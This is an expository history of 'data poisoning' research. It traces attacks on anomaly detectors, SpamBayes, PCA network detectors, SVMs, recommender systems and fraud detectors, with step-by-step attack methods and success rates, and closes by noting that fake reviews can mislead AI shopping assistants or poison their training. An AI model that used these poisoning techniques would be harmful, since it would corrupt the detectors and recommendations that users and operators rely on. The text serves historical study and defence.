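Barreno and colleagues analysed one causative attack in detail, drawing on Nelson's master's thesis of December 2005. The attack targets a very simple anomaly detector, which represents each network event as a point in space and draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points (a "hypersphere" in more than three dimensions). It flags anything outside the sphere as an anomaly. The detector retrains regularly, but only on points it has classified as normal, which keeps obvious attacks out of its training data.

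Suppose an attacker wants it to accept a particular intrusion that lies outside the sphere. He can proceed like this:

1. He sends an event that lies on the edge of the sphere, on the straight line from the centre to the intrusion. The detector accepts it.
2. The detector retrains. The average shifts slightly towards the intrusion, and the sphere moves with it.
3. He sends another event on the new edge, and continues until the sphere contains the intrusion.

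Sending all the events at once works badly because they would all lie on the original edge, and the average could never move past them. An attack over fewer rounds of retraining also needs more points. In the simplest version of the model, where the attacker supplies all the data, moving the centre by three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds but only about 10 over ten rounds.

Now suppose that the detector starts with N honest points. The first attack point moves the centre by 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(N + 2), and so on, because each one joins the average and makes it harder to shift. Adding up these steps shows that moving the centre by D radii takes at least

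N·(e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of two radii costs at least 1,000 × (e² − 1), or about 6,400. A third radius would bring the total to about 19,000.

The number of attack points needed grows exponentially only if the detector keeps all its past data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, pointed out that a practical detector has to discard old data to keep up with changes in normal traffic. If it keeps only n points and drops one at random for each new one, new points don't lose influence on the mean as more data arrives. Each attack point then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius on average, so the number needed grows linearly with the distance the attacker wants to move it. The table compares the two detectors.

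| Shift of the centre | Attack points needed if the detector keeps everything (1,000 honest points at the start) | Attack points needed if it keeps only 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point closest to the new one, which keeps the remaining data varied. In simulations, the attacker's progress was still linear. It was slow when each point had only a few dimensions, but with 100 dimensions this detector was nearly as easy to move as the one that drops points at random.

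So far the attacker has supplied every new point. If he supplies only a fraction ν, honest points keep pulling the centre back, and the further it has moved, the harder they pull. The two forces balance, on average, at a shift of

ν / (1 − ν)

radii. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can't expect to move the centre by more than about a twentieth of a radius, however long he continues, and one who controls 20% can't expect to move it by more than a quarter. This is the ratio of bad data to good, the same quantity that Kearns and Li's analysis gives for the lowest error a fixed rule can guarantee under malicious errors. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the detector goes on accepting all honest traffic. That is reasonable for small shifts but doubtful for large ones, since a sphere that has moved far enough leaves some of the honest points outside.

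Barreno and colleagues had classified this procedure as a "causative targeted integrity attack". Four years later, Kloft and Laskov called it a "poisoning attack".

### One message in a hundred

The Berkeley group's next target was SpamBayes, which had been downloaded more than 700,000 times when Nelson and colleagues attacked it in 2008. They assumed that an attacker can get messages into the victim's training data, and called this the "contamination assumption." They also imposed the limits described earlier: the attacker can't write headers, and the filter learns all his messages as spam.

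They reasoned that adding a word to an attack message can only make the victim's legitimate mail look more like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim should therefore include as many words as possible, while one who knows which message to block needs only the words in that message.

For the first case, Nelson and colleagues devised the "dictionary attack". They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the e-mail of the energy company Enron. Then they added attack messages, each containing an entire word list. One list was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. Another was the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, so it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the total, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate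 e-mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage, but Nelson and colleagues thought most users would still gain nothing from keeping the filter.

So few messages can outweigh 10,000 because most words are rare, as Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explained in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Suppose a word has occurred in five of the 5,000 ham messages and in no spam. Under Robinson's rule it scores about 0.08, which is good evidence of ham. After 101 spams containing the word, it scores about 0.95. A common word's score hardly changes. If a word occurs in 2,500 ham messages and 1,000 spams, the same attack moves its score from 0.29 to 0.30. A given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but several rare words probably will, and the attack has raised all their scores.

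Nelson and colleagues admitted that "1%" made the attack sound smaller than it was, because each attack message was very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. At that ratio, the 101 messages would have supplied about three-quarters of the tokens in the training data. Limiting message length would be an obvious precaution, but Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust to such checks.

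The "focused attack" is closer to sabotage. In the paper's example, a dishonest contractor who doesn't want a customer to receive competing bids sends the customer spam containing the names of his rivals, their products and their employees. The test used 20 legitimate messages as targets and a filter trained on 5,000 messages, and it assumed that the attacker could guess only some of the words in each target. After 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half of the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

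They tried two defences. "Reject On Negative Impact", or RONI, tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. It draws 20 messages at random for training and another 50 for testing.
2. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect message.
3. It counts how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50 test messages.
4. It repeats this five times and rejects the suspect message if the average damage is large.

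Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spams tested reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. But RONI couldn't detect the focused attack, which targets a message that hasn't arrived yet and so may do no visible damage to the mail available for testing.

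The second defence reset the filter's thresholds each time it was trained, on the theory that an attack raises the scores of spam and ham alike. This kept ham out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the messages were attacks.

Nelson and colleagues presented interference with training as a departure from earlier attacks on spam filters, most of which only tried to get spam delivered. Four years earlier, in a report from Dalhousie University, Stern, Mason and Shepherd had turned common words into signs of spam, but neither Nelson and colleagues' paper nor the 2006 paper cites it. Both papers cite Wittel and Wu, so the group knew some of the literature on padded spam. Its contribution was still considerable, because the Dalhousie attack needed spammers to cooperate, while Nelson and colleagues showed what one attacker could do with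 a hundred messages.

In 2008 they still called these attacks "causative". The word "poison" occurs once, when the caveat about token counts mentions a "poisoned inbox".

### Poison on the network

The group adopted the word in earnest the following year, in work on network traffic. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for backbone networks, the large networks that connect smaller ones. The paper's full title refers to defending against "poisoning of anomaly detectors".

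The detector regularly measures the volume of traffic on every link of the network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a set of data. The detector treats traffic that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when a large volume doesn't fit them. An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network first adds meaningless traffic, or "chaff", along that route in irregular amounts. The detector learns that traffic on this route varies a great deal, which makes it more likely to classify the later flood as normal.

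Huang and colleagues reported that the detector missed 3.67% of floods when it was trained on clean data. It missed 28% when the attacker could see the traffic at the point where he added his chaff, and the chaff increased the average load on the links by 10%.

He could also spread the work over several weeks, which the group called a "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. The detector retrained every week after removing everything it had flagged, and the attacker added slightly more chaff each time, just as the clerk copied 15% more files every week. Increases of 5% or 15% a week greatly raised the number of missed floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took much longer but were harder to notice.

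The earliest known use of the exact phrase "data poisoning" in this literature comes from the same project. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), a two-page paper by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, describes "short-term and long-term data poisoning schemes" in its abstract. An older example may exist, particularly in technical reports, since the phrase is an obvious one for people who already speak of poisoning training data.

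The group may well have picked up the vocabulary from research on worms. Newsome and colleagues had used both "poisoning" and "chaff" for attacks on signature generators, and Nelson and colleagues cited their papers in 2008.

"Causative" didn't disappear at once. Barreno and colleagues still used it, along with "mis-train", in a 2010 paper they had submitted two years earlier. Huang and colleagues kept it in 2011 as the formal name of the class, and wrote "poison" when describing what an attacker did. They used "poison" more loosely in their introduction, where they wrote that an adversary can often "poison the learner's classifications" and gave as their first example a spam message written to look like legitimate mail. That is evasion, so the ambiguity of "Bayes poison" had survived, at least in one sentence, among the researchers who had drawn the clearest line between evasion and poisoning.

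### A single altered example

By 2011, Nelson had moved to the University of Tübingen, where Laskov worked. In 2012, they and Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which defined poisoning as "a causative attack in which specially crafted attack points are injected".

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, with some allowance for examples on the wrong side. Only examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. Biggio and colleagues wanted to find the one additional training example that would do the most damage. Their method works roughly like this:

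1. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the label of the other class, and adds it to the training data.
2. He trains the SVM and measures how badly it performs on a separate set of examples.
3. He calculates which small change to his example would make the performance worse fastest. This is possible because a small change to one training example usually moves the boundary smoothly, by an amount that he can compute.
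4. He makes the change, updates the SVM, and repeats the last two steps until the damage stops increasing.

This is called gradient ascent because the attacker keeps moving the example in the direction that raises the error fastest. The method can stop where any small change would reduce the damage, even if a more damaging example exists elsewhere, but in the tests it usually found a good one. It also works when the boundary is curved.

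Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, training an SVM on 100 images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they showed in detail, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with a mislabeled but unaltered image, which did much less harm. As the attack altered it, a 7 labeled "1" gradually acquired a straighter lower stroke and came to look like something between the two digits.

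One image in 101 is again about 1% of the training data. But an SVM trained on so few images is easy to disturb, and the results varied considerably when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random samples. They assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they acknowledged was generally unrealistic, though he could use similar data of his own instead. They also assumed that he could choose the label, but pointed out that this fails for a spam filter whose users label the mail, since he controls what he sends but not how they label it. Nelson's own earlier dictionary attack, which didn't require control over labels, was weaker in theory but easier to carry out.

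Read literally, the 2012 definition leaves out the attack for which Rubinstein and colleagues had used the phrase "data poisoning", because that attack doesn't inject any points into the training data. Huang and colleagues had distinguished an attacker who inserts his own examples from one who can alter existing examples to a limited extent. The attacker on the backbone network is of the second type. Each training example measures all the traffic in a certain period, and he can only add to that traffic by injecting chaff into the network. Biggio and colleagues nevertheless listed the attack among earlier studies of poisoning.

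### From abstracts to titles

The earliest titles found with the exact phrase date from 2016. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford published *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, which covers models that forecast a series of numbers from its past values, and another paper that year used the phrase for attacks on recommender systems. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang used it in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, where they calculated limits on the damage that a broad family of attacks could do. They described data poisoning as the injection of false training data by malicious users. That description fits a mislabeled digit, but it fits the dictionary attack awkwardly, because every message in that attack was spam and was correctly labeled as spam.

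Biggio and Roli noted that causative and exploratory attacks were by then "more commonly known as" poisoning and evasion. The table lists the terms by date.

| Year | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | "adversarial classification", for evasion |
| 2005 | Lowd and Meek | "adversarial learning", for evasion |
| 2006 | Barreno and colleagues | "causative attack", "mis-train" |
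| 2008 | Nelson and colleagues | "causative attack", "contamination assumption" |
| 2009 | Rubinstein and colleagues | "poisoning" in titles, "data poisoning" in an abstract |
| 2010 | Kloft and Laskov | "poisoning attack" |
| 2010 | Barreno and colleagues | "causative attack", "mis-train" |
| 2011 | Huang and colleagues | "causative attack" for the class, "poison" as a verb |
| 2012 | Biggio and colleagues | "poisoning", defined as a kind of causative attack |
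| 2016 | Alfeld and colleagues | "data poisoning" in a title |
| 2017 | Steinhardt and colleagues | "data poisoning" in a title |
| 2017 | Biggio and Roli | "poisoning" as the commoner name for "causative" |
| 2022 | Cinà and colleagues | "data poisoning attacks" |

None of these writers explained why they preferred one word to the other. "Poisoning" has the advantage that a reader can guess what it means. It also suggests harm, which "causative" doesn't.

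The word came into use before the number of papers grew. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, searched Google Scholar for papers from each year. The first two rows below count papers with the search terms in their titles and abstracts, and the third counts papers with them anywhere in the record or text.

| Search terms | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
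|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "poison attack machine learning" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 22 |
| "poisoning attack supervised learning" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| "poisoning attack supervised learning", anywhere | 3,789 | 2,836 | 2,265 | 1,293 | 1,009 | 3,489 | 3,031 | 2,263 | 6,511 |

Interest clearly rose after 2017, but the exact numbers are unreliable. The first row shows no papers for 2016, although at least two that year had "Data Poisoning Attacks" in their titles. The searches also begin a year too late to include the paper on SVMs. The third row falls by almost three-quarters between 2013 and 2017 and then rises more than sixfold, which is hard to believe of a single research topic. It probably includes many papers unrelated to attacks on learning systems. Qiu didn't count "causative" or the exact phrase "data poisoning", so the table can't show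 one replacing the other.

Qiu's survey also shows how later categories can distort earlier work. It classes the Berkeley group's attacks on SpamBayes as "label flipping", in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples, although nobody changed any labels in those attacks.

### Was 2006 the beginning?

Biggio and Roli wrote that, to their knowledge, the earliest poisoning attacks appeared between 2006 and 2010. They listed the attack by Newsome and colleagues on signature generators, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the chaff on the backbone network and the attacks on detectors with a moving centre.

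As a claim about who did it first, this is at least a year too late. Newsome and colleagues had already misled Polygraph's training in May 2005, using worms whose copies shared meaningless patterns. Stern and colleagues had spoiled a spam filter's training data in March 2004, and had called it poisoning. One could exclude the 2004 experiment because no single attacker could have carried it out, but a worm author could have mounted the 2005 attack alone. If a theoretical attack counts, as it seems to for the detector with a moving centre, Kearns and Li's 1988 argument also has a good claim to be first.

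The dates are a much better guide to when a connected literature formed. From 2006 on, the researchers cited one another and often worked together. Nelson co-authored the papers of 2006, 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012. Later researchers could easily overlook work that the first of these papers did not mention.

As the word "poisoning" became broader, the list of earlier attacks it covered also grew. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues wrote that poisoning had previously been studied only for simple anomaly detection methods. That left out the worm papers and even their coauthor Nelson's earlier attack on SpamBayes, which they cited elsewhere for a different purpose. Biggio and Roli later included both. Cinà and colleagues' examples of data poisoning include the 2006 fake worms of Perdisci and colleagues, who had called the method "noise injection".

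*Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* (2024) gives the example of a malicious company that floods people with spam mentioning a competitor, until their filters treat the competitor's name as a sign of spam and block its promotions. The article calls this data poisoning and credits Nelson and colleagues with describing it "already in 2008". Freedom to Tinker had described almost the same trick in June 2004, with a film title in place of the company's name.

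## The view that fraud and fake reviews were data poisoning under other names

According to the fraud account, phone companies, banks and online shops were dealing with data poisoning before researchers named it. A company that floods people with spam about a competitor is planting false evidence where others will rely on it, and businesses already knew that kind of dishonesty well. Thieves disguised stolen phone calls as a customer's own, and sellers praised their products under invented names. The account's strongest point is that these attackers were real and had money to gain, whereas worm authors had hardly any signature generators to mislead. But it groups together very different practices, and some support it much better than others.

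### Bandits who changed their habits

In the 1990s, American mobile phones broadcast two identification numbers without encryption. A thief with fairly cheap equipment could pick them up and program them into another phone, and the network then billed his calls to the customer. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, called these thieves "bandits" and put the cost of mobile phone fraud in the United States at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They worked for the phone company NYNEX, where they built a detector called DC-1 that learned from past fraud:

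1. For each account that a bandit had used, a program compared the fraudulent calls with the customer's own and derived rules, such as "night-time calls from the Bronx are probably fraudulent". It kept rules that held for many accounts.
2. DC-1 measured how each customer normally behaved, using 30 days without fraud. If a customer averaged 5 minutes of night-time calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a night with 15 minutes was five standard deviations above normal.
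3. It learned how much weight to give each of these measurements, and raised an alarm if the weighted total was high enough.

Fawcett and Provost tested DC-1 on 5,000 "account-days", each being one day's calls on one account. A fifth of the days included fraud. They estimated that DC-1's missed frauds and false alarms cost $5,403, compared with $6,557 for a combination of thirteen existing methods and about $18,100 for doing nothing.

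They wanted a detector that could learn because bandits "constantly change their strategies". By the time an expert had tuned a system by hand, the fraud might look different. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, described the same problem in other industries. For example, a 1970 law required American banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, so money launderers split their money into smaller deposits at different banks. Criminals adapted so readily that a pessimist could conclude that "only the incompetent money launderers are detected".

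Nearly all of this is evasion. A bandit who starts calling in the afternoon instead of the evening changes his own behaviour but not the detector. The $10,000 limit was a fixed rule that wasn't derived from data. Fawcett and Provost expected bandits to avoid a detector that adapted quickly and look for "easier prey", which would be odd if they wanted to corrupt it. Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 game between a classifier and an adversary fits this history better than the poisoning papers do.

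### Undetected fraud in the training data

Evasion can still damage the next version of a detector, because unnoticed fraud goes into the records as legitimate activity. The phone company learned of most cloning when customers complained about their bills, and the company then credited the disputed calls. Fawcett and Provost labeled the credited calls as fraudulent. They knew this would miss recent fraud, so they waited two weeks before retrieving the data.

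Bolton and Hand described the same problem with credit cards and pointed out that a bank may not know how much fraud it has recorded as legitimate. They knew of statistical research on mislabeled training examples, but knew of no one who had applied it to fraud detection.

Suppose fraudsters invent a trick that doesn't resemble anything honest customers do, and use it 200 times before the bank retrains its detector. The bank discovers 50 of these frauds and records the other 150 as legitimate. In the new training data, three-quarters of the transactions of this type are labeled legitimate, so the detector learns to accept them. The mislabeled newsletters in the malicious-error example have a similar effect, but here the fraudsters only wanted each transaction to go through and didn't plan to change what the detector learned.

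The length of the delay matters. Card fraud usually comes to light fairly soon, but Bolton and Hand noted that investigators may take years to identify a transfer as money laundering and will probably never trace every such transfer. Waiting two weeks would do little for a detector trained on money laundering records.

A customer's profile can go wrong in the same way. In the example above, suppose a bandit had already been making 10 extra minutes of calls from the Bronx on half of the 30 nights that DC-1 used to learn what was normal. The average would be 10 minutes instead of 5, and the standard deviation about 5.4 instead of 2. A night with 15 minutes would then be only 0.9 standard deviations above normal. Fawcett and Provost avoided this by using only accounts they knew had no fraud in the first 30 days, which a phone company can't always arrange.

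Systems that never stop learning are more exposed. Burge and Shawe-Taylor, in *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, described a detector that sorted phone calls by comparing them with typical examples, and these examples kept changing to follow long-term trends. Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, went further and updated a customer's profile, or "signature", after every call. The signature holds the estimated probability of each kind of call, and the update is

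new probability = (1 − w) × old probability + w × x,

where x is 1 for the kind of call just made and 0 for every other kind. With w = 0.05, each call counts for 5% of the new estimate.

Suppose a customer makes 2% of her calls in the evening, while half of all known fraudulent calls are evening calls. The system scores a call by the logarithm of the fraud probability divided by the customer's, so an evening call on her account scores ln(0.50/0.02), or about 3.2, which is suspicious. If the system learned from ten evening calls made by a fraudster on her account, its estimate of her share of evening calls would rise to about 41%, and the next evening call would score only 0.2.

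Cahill and colleagues prevented this by checking each call before the system learned from it. The system learns from calls that look legitimate and ignores very suspicious ones. It learns from mildly suspicious calls only some of the time, and less often the higher they score. A patient fraudster could still influence what the system learns, since a small positive score may mean either a slight change in the customer's habits or "a subtle case of fraud". Cahill and colleagues also wrote that sophisticated fraudsters deliberately kept their activity on each account low enough to escape most systems.

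Bolton and Hand cited this work in 2002, so designers of phone-fraud systems were already protecting training data from criminals' behaviour about two years before Stern and colleagues damaged a spam filter. This is the best evidence that business met the problem early, but it shows designers guarding against contamination, not a fraudster making calls in order to change a profile. Fawcett and Provost listed undetected fraud among the sources of "errors and noise" in their data. They also listed an accidental source, the company's crediting process, which sometimes overwrote parts of a record and led the program to learn that "cell site 0" was a strong sign of fraud.

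There may have been deliberate attacks that never reached the literature. Companies did not release their data, and Bolton and Hand explained that publishing the details of a detection method would help criminals avoid it. The published record is therefore bound to be incomplete, which makes it uncertain what fraudsters did but isn't evidence that they poisoned anything.

### Five fake ratings

People who manipulate ratings have a more direct reason to plant false data. Suppose a product has 20 ratings with an average of 3.0 stars, and the seller adds five 5-star ratings from invented customers. The new average is

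(20 × 3.0 + 5 × 5) / 25 = 85 / 25 = 3.4.

Every shopper sees the same increase.

A recommender system predicts how much a particular person will like something she hasn't rated. One common method, collaborative filtering, finds people whose past ratings resemble hers and relies on their opinions. Five invented customers who had rated only the seller's product would have little influence, because the system would have no other ratings to compare with anyone's. The attacker therefore has to make them rate other products too.

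*Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides, has a small example in which the system relies on the one user most similar to another user, Alice. The table shows the users' ratings and how closely each user's ratings of the first four items correlate with Alice's. A correlation of 1 means two people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means they move in opposite directions.

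| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Seller's item | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake user | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

Without the fake user, Alice's nearest neighbour is User 2, and the system predicts that she would give the seller's item 2 stars. The fake user has copied three of her four ratings, which makes it her nearest neighbour and raises the prediction to 5. The item's plain average rises only from 3.0 to 3.4, as in the first example.

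Relying on several neighbours may not prevent manipulation. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (January 2005), gives an example in which an author called Eve adds five fake profiles that closely match those of existing users, except that all five rate her book highly. Two of the three nearest neighbours of a user called Alice are then fakes, and the system recommends the book to her.

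### Shills at the cinema

Attackers seldom know Alice's ratings, so researchers tested attacks that require less information. In *Promoting Recommendations*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) pointed out that comparisons of recommender systems had ignored how well the systems would withstand malicious users. They described several ways to attack such a system and reported experiments. Their work came more than a year before Stern and colleagues' experiment on spam filters, so if a recommender counts as a learning system, recommender researchers tested data poisoning first. At least some of these researchers also knew the theory and were citing Kearns and Li by 2002.

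Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, ran a larger test using data from MovieLens, a film recommender that their research group operated. (A shill poses as a satisfied customer but secretly works for the seller.) The data contained almost a million ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that 7,463 users had given to 3,404 films. Lam and Riedl chose 22 target films, ranging from obscure ones to old favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who gave all 22 films the highest rating.

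The fake users also rated every other film, so that they would have rated films in common with every user. "RandomBots" gave random ratings centered on 3.6, the site-wide average. "AverageBots" centered their ratings on each film's own average, which many sites publish.

Lam and Riedl attacked two kinds of recommender. The user-based kind looks for people like Alice, as in the examples above, and in this study it used up to 20 of them. The item-based kind looks for films that people have rated much as they rated the target film, then checks how Alice rated those. The table shows the average rise in the target films' predicted ratings and the increase in how often these films appeared among a user's top 40 recommendations.

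| Fake users added | User-based: predicted rating | User-based: top 40 | Item-based: predicted rating | Item-based: top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 RandomBots | +0.50 | +711% | +0.03 | +150% |
| 100 RandomBots | +0.83 | +1,649% | +0.07 | +229% |
| 25 AverageBots | +1.03 | +1,286% | +0.36 | +158% |
| 100 AverageBots | +1.30 | +1,918% | +0.47 | +117% |

Before the attack, a list of 40 films from the user-based system contained an average of 0.57 target films. With 100 AverageBots, it contained about 11, or half of the targets. The average list from the item-based system contained less than one target film even after these attacks. Its percentages look large only because it had recommended the targets so rarely before.

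Fake users could also push films down. When 100 AverageBots gave the target films the lowest rating, the films appeared about 75% less often in the user-based lists and 71% less often in the item-based ones. But when 100 RandomBots did the same in the item-based system, the films appeared more than three times as often, and Lam and Riedl weren't sure why.

The number of fake users understates the size of the attack. The 100 fakes were only 1.3% of all users, but each rated every film, so together they supplied about 340,000 ratings, or a quarter of the total. The average genuine user had rated 134 films, so new users who had rated more than 3,000 would have been easy to spot. Counting messages similarly understates the size of Nelson and colleagues' attack, because their spam messages were very long.

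Lam and Riedl had not tried to hide the fakes. They wanted to know whether an operator would notice the attack from the average error of the recommender's predictions, the usual measure of its quality. That error rose by at most 0.023 of a star, because the attack affected only 22 films.

An attack could also distort the ratings of genuine users. Lam and Riedl cited an earlier experiment in which users who saw a manipulated prediction tended to move their own ratings towards it. A genuine user might therefore give an extra star to a film with an inflated prediction. The system would learn from that rating too, and removing the fake accounts would leave it in place.

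Later researchers called these attacks "profile injection" and looked for versions that needed less information. In a "bandwagon" attack, the fake users give high ratings to blockbusters, which anyone can identify and many people have rated. According to *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, this raised predictions in user-based systems by about 1.5 stars when there were 3% as many fake users as real ones, which would be 30,000 fake accounts on a site with a million users. It moved predictions in item-based systems by only about 0.15 stars, but an attack designed for those systems, which linked the target to other items that a particular audience liked, succeeded.

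According to the same slides, no information on a large real attack was public, but there were smaller incidents. Lam and Riedl reported that Amazon had discovered abuse of its recommenders on at least two occasions, and that eBay was continually dealing with users who bought good feedback to improve their reputations. So sellers did try to influence such systems, but the precise measurements of what fake profiles can do come from researchers' experiments.

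### Li and colleagues change the name

In 2005, Burke and colleagues came close to the modern definition of data poisoning when they wrote that attackers might introduce biased data to make a system "adapt" to their advantage. The term appeared in this field in 2016, in a paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*.

The recommenders they studied give each user and each item a short list of numbers instead of searching for neighbours. The system predicts a user's rating of an item by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings.

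In the simplest case, each list has one number. Suppose four people, each with the number 2, have given a film 2 stars. The film's number is then 1, since 2 × 1 = 2. Four fake users who also have the number 2 now give it 5 stars. If the users' numbers stay the same, the film's number that best fits all eight ratings is 1.75, and the prediction for anyone with the number 2 rises from 2 stars to 3.5. Predictions for everyone else rise in the same proportion, even for people who have nothing in common with the fake users.

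Lam and Riedl had used simple rules to generate the fake ratings, but Li and colleagues calculated them by gradient ascent, the method Biggio and colleagues had used against SVMs. The attacker could aim to make all predictions worse, to promote or demote particular items, or to combine these aims. Another version of the attack made the fake ratings look more like real users' ratings.

The new name was therefore partly a relabeling, since O'Mahony and colleagues had already studied the threat of invented customers with false ratings in 2002. But it came with a method from research on poisoning classifiers, and it brought two groups of researchers closer together. The name was still in use in 2023, when Shams and Leith listed "Data Poisoning Attacks" among the keywords of *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, which looks for attacks by tracking changes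 in an item's vector.

### Fake reviews and farmed links

In 2008, Jindal and Liu named misleading or useless product reviews "opinion spam". The term covered reviews that discussed only a brand and texts that weren't reviews at all, but false reviews written to promote or damage a product were harder to detect. People can't reliably tell these from honest ones, so Jindal and Liu had few labeled examples for training a detector. They noticed that spammers often saved work by posting nearly the same review many times, so they used such duplicates on Amazon as examples of fakes.

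This solution has the same weakness as the phone companies' billing records. A spammer who writes a new text each time leaves no duplicates, so his reviews enter the training data labeled as honest. He evades the detector and, probably without thinking about it, makes the next one slightly worse.

Websites faced a similar problem with links. Google's founders published a formula in 1998, called PageRank, that treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from highly ranked pages:

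rank of a page = 0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum of its votes),

where each page that links to it contributes its own rank, divided by the number of links it contains. A page with no incoming links has a rank of 0.15. If someone creates 100 such pages, each with a single link to his shop, they add 100 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75, to the shop's rank. A group of pages built for this purpose is called a link farm.

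Burke and colleagues thought Google's use of links was a good defence against pages with misleading keywords, because a page's author can't easily control which other sites link to it. Spammers attack that defence with link farms, which are groups of sites set up to create such links.

Volunteers can have the same effect without building a link farm. In a "Google bomb", many people link to one page using the same phrase so that the page appears in searches for that phrase. In the best-known example, from 2003, bloggers used the words "miserable failure" to link to George W. Bush's official biography until it became Google's first result for those words.

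### Is there a model?

One obvious objection to calling all of this data poisoning is that a fake review deceives the people who read it, whether or not any machine learns from it. Lam and Riedl recalled that Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 to promoting films with quotations from critics who did not exist, a deception that involved no learning system. A shop can also calculate an average rating without machine learning. If every false statement in a record is data poisoning, the term covers most fraud and no longer distinguishes attacks on learning systems.

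Someone who holds that fake reviews were data poisoning can reply that ratings become training data as soon as somebody fits a model to them. The fake customer gives the same five stars whether or not the shop does this, and he may not know what it does with them. This is a good reply, but it makes whether a fake review counts as data poisoning depend on the shop's software, and it excludes many of the historical examples.

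It also needs some care, because an average can itself be a fitted model. The Berkeley group's anomaly detector learned only an average, but it used that average to judge new traffic, so shifting the average was clearly an attack on a learner. A product's star rating only summarises the ratings it has received. The best test therefore seems to be whether a system fits something to the manipulated record and then uses the result to judge a case outside that record. The table applies this test.

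| Practice | Is a model fitted to the false record and used on new cases? |
|---|---|
| A bandit changes when or where he calls | No, he deceives a detector that has already been trained |
| Unnoticed fraud enters the next training set as legitimate | Yes, though usually as a side effect |
| Fake ratings raise a product's displayed average | No |
| Fake profiles become a user's neighbours | Yes, on most definitions of learning |
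| Fake ratings change the numbers in a factorization model | Yes |
| Fake reviews mislead shoppers | No |
| Fake reviews enter a detector's training data as honest | Yes |
| Link farms and Google bombs raise a page's rank | No, if the engine only applies a fixed formula |

The neighbour-based recommender is the hardest case to classify. It stores users' profiles and looks them up to make a prediction, a little like a name server using its cache. But it also works out from the data whose opinions should count, and predicts ratings nobody has given. Machine learning researchers have long treated such methods as learning, so it would be odd to stop counting them as learning only when someone attacks them.

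Whether link farms count as data poisoning is less clear than the table suggests. PageRank uses links from across the web, so a link farm that promotes the attacker's shop can also raise a page the farm never mentions, if the shop links to it. But PageRank's formula is fixed in advance, not fitted to examples. If a search engine trained a ranking model on links or clicks, a link farm could corrupt its training data.

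AI shopping assistants make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a fake review is data poisoning. If an assistant reads a product's reviews when a customer asks about it, a fake review can mislead the assistant much as it would mislead a person, without changing the underlying model. This resembles planting content for chatbots to find. If the company later trains the assistant on those reviews, or on the purchases that followed its advice, the fake review also poisons the training data.

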